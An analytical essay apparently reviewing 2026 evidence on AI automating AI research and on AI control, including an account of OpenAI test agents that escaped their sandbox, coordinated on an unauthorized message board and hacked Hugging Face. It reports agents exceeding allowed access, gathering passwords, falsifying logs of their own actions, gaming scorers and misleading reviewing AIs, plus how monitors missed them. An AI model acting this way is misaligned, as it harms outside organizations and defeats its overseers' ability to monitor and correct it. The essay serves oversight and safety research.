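For useful skills, Redwood's benchmark is an AI that speeds up research about thirtyfold. Nobody outside the AI companies is well placed to measure progress towards it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests cannot show how much AIs are accelerating AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Nearly all the figures therefore come from the companies themselves.

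Anthropic published the most detailed measurement of AI's role in AI research and development in September 2026. It graded tasks on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

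IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the grades. Greenblatt had complained a few months earlier that Claude models oversold their own work, so there is some reason to worry about having Claude models grade Claude.

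The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the shares correspond to working time, and Claude instantly finishes the 26% it leads while everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also doubles the speed of the 64% on which it only collaborates, the figure rises to about 2.4, still far short of thirty. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

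METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AIs can do, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question wording, especially since people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AIs could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. This objection also applies to Redwood's thresholds, because an AI that sped up research fivefold would shorten the time to uncontrollable AI without counting as transformatively useful.

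Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had published an update on automating research earlier in September. OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. Suppose half of the eight-hour tasks given to such a system still need human help. If human time limits the pace, a thirtyfold speedup leaves people an average of 16 minutes per task, or about half an hour for each task that needs help.

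So the companies' figures describe AIs that do a great deal of the work and speed it up by an unknown amount, probably far less than thirtyfold. They also offer some support for another of Redwood's premises, that AIs can stay useful while people monitor them. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed finished work and passed about 50 cases a week to people. This monitoring seems to slow the agents very little. But the low blocking rate is not evidence that the monitors catch what they should, because a monitor that missed everything would block even less.

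### Research that people can check, and research that they can't

Wentworth and Gillen doubted that AIs could do alignment research, as opposed to research in general, because so much of it is hard to check. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested this on contrasting tasks and got very different results. Both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference probably has more to do with the tasks than with the AI.

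In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It repeated this for up to two days, sharing results with the other four.

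The scoring made it hard to succeed by a trick. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five such shares, which is lower than an ordinary average when the results are uneven. A method with shares of 50%, 50% and 2% would score 17% rather than 34%. The researchers also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

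The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison, because the people had up to eight hours each and could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the humans submitted about four ideas per fault. If every idea were equally good and scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above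 average, compared with about one for the best of four.

In an early form of the situation Redwood has in mind, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised that version's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Three of the study's authors have ties to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, or work closely with people who do, so Anthropic was partly testing its own products.

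The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave the agents no score to optimize. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data has changed. They gave an agent six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude, and time on specialized chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference.

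Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and done all the engineering without help, which most of the researchers had not expected. But they lacked judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those the original researchers had started with, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

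The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

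Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the question, which could have biased them. But the scores were low enough that a little bias would not have changed the outcome.

The agents in the first study could find out within about an hour whether an idea had worked, and could try dozens more. In the second, an expert needed days to judge whether the work was good. That difference probably explains most of the gap, since trial and error can replace judgement when each trial produces a reliable score. An agent still needs judgement to choose which question to ask, and to recognize when a disappointing result means that the whole approach is wrong.

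The rejected papers did not look right to their readers, so they were not quite the slop that Wentworth fears. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and noticed that the agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish two cases. In the first, AIs fail to solve the problem and people know it. In the second, the research looks compelling but contains serious errors that nobody detects. The second is much worse, because developers would go ahead. On this evidence, AIs of mid-2026 mostly fail in the first way when they try to do original research.

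That is only partly reassuring. The reviewers had spent months on the very question they were judging. Nobody reviewing research on aligning a superintelligence will have that advantage, because nobody yet knows how to align one. Better models will also write more convincing papers, perhaps before they do better research.

Scores can also mislead, because an AI can pursue the score instead of the goal. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier result, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. The monitors caught no cheating in the winning methods. The researchers point out that a scheming AI would try harder to avoid detection than their agents did.

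So far, then, AIs are relatively better at persuasion than at research, the reverse of what Christiano very weakly expected. Current models out-argue champion debaters in text but cannot yet write an acceptable paper on an open question. This is more a warning to Redwood than a refutation of its argument, which fails only if a dangerous skill becomes wildly superhuman before AIs become transformatively useful. The measurements show no dangerous skill at that level, but they also show that AIs are still some way from being transformatively useful, so such a skill could still appear first.

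AIs may also find capabilities research easier than safety research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will progress more slowly than capabilities because feedback is harder to get. The harder faults may show up only after days of an AI's work, and some have no test at all. Controlled AIs would then speed up the arrival of uncontrollable AI more than the preparations for it, unless developers made up the difference by putting much more effort into safety. By Anthropic's count, safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the part that AIs were driving. According to IT之家, Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so these shares understate the effort.

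## The 2026 incidents and the dispute over warning signs

Tests of hacking skill show what AIs can do when told to attack something. In 2026, several AIs under test also attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents give some evidence about why safeguards fail and how companies and governments respond. Redwood's argument depends on that response as well as the safeguards, because Redwood counts catching an AI in the act as a success.

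### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, played a smaller part.

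Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents called it unethical and left, but once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board soon took part.

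Tasks that looked impossible caused most of the trouble. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had already solved.

The agents had already found a way to get the answers by cheating. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

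The agents were breaking rules to pass a test rather than behaving well while they waited for a chance at power, so this was not scheming, but it was still worrying. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group, and others risked failing their tasks to get information for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious attempts at this, aimed at the scorer and not at people, but could not rule out subtler cases.

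Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a true "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is trying to evade human control. It then asks how far a smarter version of the same AI would have gone to cover its tracks, or to avoid being switched off before it got its score.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

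OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
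| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents found Hugging Face passwords and broke into its systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
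| 19 and 20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents, which had by then broken into OpenAI's own systems too | OpenAI began stopping the tests and realized that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting to discover that its agents had attacked another company. By contrast, the AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the break-in. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

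Part of the cause was unforeseen. The agents combined software flaws that the maintainers didn't know about, and their cooperation surprised even specialists. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that before investigating, she assumed a few agents had happened to escape separately.

The rest was an ordinary lapse. OpenAI already had monitors that read its AIs' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It had also left off the protections that its customers' models have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that those protections would have detected the attack. In an evaluation that OpenAI created after the attack, the usual customer setup and instructions could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold.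 (That figure is about what a model tries to do. A scheming AI might not be so responsive to instructions.)

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about this attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, but the staff on duty saw no need to stop. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

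Training had made the problem worse. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent got a high score by copying the program it was supposed to recreate.

In Carlsmith's terms, people failed to foresee the plan but could recognize it under way, and some did. The agents didn't need the wildly superhuman skills that Redwood thinks would defeat control. This is somewhat reassuring, but known incidents are a biased sample because overseers couldn't have reported a strategy they were unable to recognize.

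### Incidents elsewhere, and another at OpenAI

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during hacking tests. The breaches happened because people had set the tests up wrongly. The earliest tests took place in April, about three months before the public heard about them. Axios reports that Meta has made a similar admission.

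Another case came from cyber tests that AISI had permitted. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a Claude agent that resorted to social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Human hackers routinely do this, so a tester could have expected it. IST places this case and two others involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at the same level on its scale for loss of control, and asks whether the leading companies have crossed a common capability threshold.

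OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. The company said an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within days, much faster than the earlier eight weeks. A gap in a filter is again a familiar kind of failure. But this one came after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its safeguards, and this time the company couldn't explain the failure by saying it had left them off.

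### Catching an AI as a success

Redwood Research judges a set of safeguards by whether a scheming AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone caught it. It counts catching the AI first as a success, reasoning that a catch would make it clear that there is a serious problem and make shutting down until someone has a credible solution "far more likely".

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* adds that the AI faces a first critical try of its own, because it may never get another good chance if it fails once. The essay recommends that companies commit in advance to stop using a model that tries to escape, because many people will oppose a shutdown. Some customers, for example, may have contracts that penalize the company whenever the model is unavailable.

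How much it helps to catch an escape attempt depends on what the company does next. Suppose safeguards catch 99% of attempts and the rest succeed. If the company shuts the AI down after the first catch, the risk of a successful escape is 1%. If the company keeps running the AI unchanged, with the same safeguards, the AI has about a 63% chance of escaping at least once in 100 attempts.

Most companies would presumably fall somewhere in between. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers a company that keeps using an AI it knows to be scheming, but learns from each attempt it catches by fixing the flaws the AI tried to use and training its monitors on real examples. Redwood guesses that continuing this way would add one to five times the risk the company had already run before the first catch.

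A simple model shows what this guess requires. Suppose each catch multiplies the next attempt's chance of success by r. If these chances are small, all the later attempts together add about

r / (1 − r)

times the risk of the first. For the added risk to be one to five times as large, r has to lie between one half and five sixths. So each catch must cut the AI's chances by at least a sixth, every time.

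In early July, OpenAI staff closed the flaws they knew about, but agents regained internet access and set up a new message board on the day the rebuilt service came back. The staff had treated this as a security problem and had not realized that the agents were cooperating, and people can learn from catching misbehavior only if they understand it.

In the same essay, Redwood doubts that a company would shut down at all. It thinks continuing might occasionally be justified if the scheming AI could greatly reduce the danger from other AIs. But it says that a reasonable company that catches a production model trying to escape or sabotage research should, at minimum, tell the public and stop nearly all use of every model at least as capable. The company should resume only if independent experts agree that this is the best way to reduce risk, and it should publish their reasons beforehand. Redwood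 guesses that companies won't be this responsible.

Shlegeris had become pessimistic on similar grounds. He told 80,000 Hours that people know of perhaps 40 measures, none of them very hard, that would remove much of the problem, but that he had drastically lowered his estimate of how many of these measures AI companies have the time or appetite to adopt. OpenAI's unused monitors are a good example of such a measure.

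### Kulveit's objection and Greenblatt's reply

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in March 2025. He worried that control might increase the chance of an existential catastrophe even if companies applied it properly.

Kulveit expects AI accidents to come in a fairly smooth range of sizes. He thinks control prevents the small and moderately large ones that would frighten society into acting, and leaves the failures that come later, from smarter and stealthier AIs. He compares the problem to aviation safety, where people often knew about a danger but governments acted only after a fatal crash. His example from AI is Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which unsettled many people outside the AI companies in 2023. He guesses that good control measures would have kept the public from ever seeing it. The public response to an accident might be blunt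 or misguided, but he thinks even a blunt response could be good.

Greenblatt thought that catching AIs misbehaving yields more evidence than letting them succeed. He replied to Kulveit that it would be rather surprising if the best way to get evidence of bad behaviour were to avoid looking for it. Kulveit's argument requires accidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong and useful response, and that carry little risk of ending in catastrophe. The clearest example Greenblatt could think of was an AI able to escape and do obvious damage, but with less than a 1% chance of ultimately succeeding. He thought such a case was unlikely.

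His reason was that an AI seeking power has mostly quiet options. It can sabotage research, run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, or manipulate the staff. If nobody looks for these things, the AI succeeds without causing a public accident that people could learn from. Escape was the only option on his list that might provoke a stronger reaction if people discovered it late. He didn't expect public accidents, or at least not deadly ones, until it was too late for them to help. He also said he would be much less excited about control if producing evidence were its only benefit.

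Kulveit asked who "we" are when we get the evidence. Greenblatt had meant the AI company, but a safety team that catches its model misbehaving has to persuade management, and Kulveit didn't expect management to do anything as drastic as shutting down. A public accident puts the evidence in front of governments and everybody else. Kulveit also distrusted Greenblatt's method of listing ways an AI might fail and reasoning from the list. Another participant doubted that strange incidents would move the public either, and expected a real response only when large numbers of people began losing their jobs.

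Their disagreement is partly about probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose one public accident has a 30% chance of prompting an adequate response, and control replaces it with five catches inside a company. If each catch has a 5% chance of prompting the same response, the five together have about a 23% chance, so control avoids the accident but makes an adequate response less likely. If publishing the catches raises the chance to 10% each, the total is about 41%. These figures support Kulveit if the catches stay secret and Greenblatt if the company publishes them.

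### What companies and governments did

The attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of accident Kulveit had in mind. The AIs did visible damage but had no apparent chance of taking over, and the safeguards that would probably have stopped them were not running. The attack also allows a rough comparison between private and public evidence of the same misbehaviour.

People inside OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June, but these had very little effect and the tests continued. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the world was lucky to find out at all, and that it found out partly because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI probably felt forced to follow.

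After the announcement, OpenAI isolated the research model, as it confirmed in an update on 28 July (OpenAI, 2026). It later paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped its riskier training for several weeks.

Employees of the AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies must coordinate to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that until the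 attack he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down.

Politicians reacted too. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists a letter to OpenAI with 23 questions from 30 members of Congress. Greg Casar, who led the group, called OpenAI's reply "insufficient". Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

This response went far beyond what the private warnings produced, but it fell well short of a shutdown. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Altman was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in public use, and OpenAI began releasing its more capable Astra model on 3 September, less than three weeks before the next incident.

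That incident brought a stronger reaction. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which press reports said had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

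Redwood was right that catching an AI makes its developer more likely to stop using it, at least for a while and for some models. OpenAI met part of Redwood's minimum standard after July by disclosing the incident and withdrawing the main model, but it kept some models of similar ability running and set its own conditions for restarting. Redwood wrote that standard for scheming, however, and might expect companies to do more if they caught an AI plainly trying to gain power. OpenAI also says it tightened its safeguards partly because of what Astra could do, so the attack does not explain everything that followed.

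The comparison supports Kulveit fairly well, because a moderate public accident did happen and it moved people whom the internal alerts had not. However, the damage to Hugging Face was only part of what alarmed them, and much of the alarm came from the agents' messages and reasoning. Investigators could read these because OpenAI had kept records, so understanding what the accident meant depended on the kind of examination that Greenblatt favours.

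Companies sometimes act on problems they catch themselves. The notes to Redwood Research's podcast episode *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident* mention another unreleased OpenAI model that got out of its test environment and posted a contribution to a public software project. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and disclosed this the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. However, pausing one experimental model is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing a product.

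Cotra thinks the July attack may be the last warning this clear. The agents' cooperation and ambition worried her far more than the damage did, and she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, AIs would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorized operation running inside an AI company. The July agents made little effort to deceive people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have if people, rather than a scorer, had stood in their way.

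If she is right, public accidents will become a poorer source of evidence just as the danger grows. Kulveit, however, had argued that hiding is hard and that even quite smart AIs will make mistakes when they try it. The July agents' behavior can't settle this disagreement, because they weren't really trying to hide from people.

### Who gets to see the evidence

Outsiders know this much about the attack because OpenAI chose to publish the details. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that no law required the company to publish so much. European law requires developers to report serious incidents. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that this duty applies only after a company puts a model on the market, and the research model that led the attack was never for sale.

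OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered and could remove confidential material, though the investigators reported no important removals beyond those they mentioned. The later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was outside the investigation's scope, and in early September 80,000 Hours noted that there was still no independent account of it.

The investigators also had some 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words long or close to it, which was far too much to read themselves. They delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Overseers who rely on AI help against a scheming AI would face a worse version of this problem.

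A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. He wanted outside investigators to have the same kind of access and independence as the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if necessary. Such access would be one answer to Kulveit's question about who sees the evidence. METR has asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the inquiries METR wants might take weeks or months and would examine how training produced the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work.

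Such inquiries begin after something has gone wrong. A safety case, which OpenAI called for in September, is a structured argument, made beforehand and supported by evidence, that a particular use of an AI is safe enough. In Redwood's version, the company describes the procedure it will follow, claims that the total risk of catastrophe under that procedure is below some limit, such as 2%, and gives its evidence. The procedure can include a promise to stop if the company finds strong evidence of scheming. To start again, the company would have to make a new case that took those findings into account.

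Requiring a safety case would make catching misbehavior more useful, because the company would have agreed in advance how to respond. If OpenAI had needed a safety case for its tests, the case would presumably have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet. The team that saw them do so in late May would have disproved that claim, whether or not anyone understood what the agents were doing, and OpenAI would have had to stop and explain.

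A safety case is only as reliable as its evidence. If Redwood is right that a measured risk below 1% may really be 5% to 20%, a company could appear to meet a 2% limit while far exceeding it. The rules would also have to cover testing. All of the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer happened during testing, so a safety case required only before release would have come too late for all of them.
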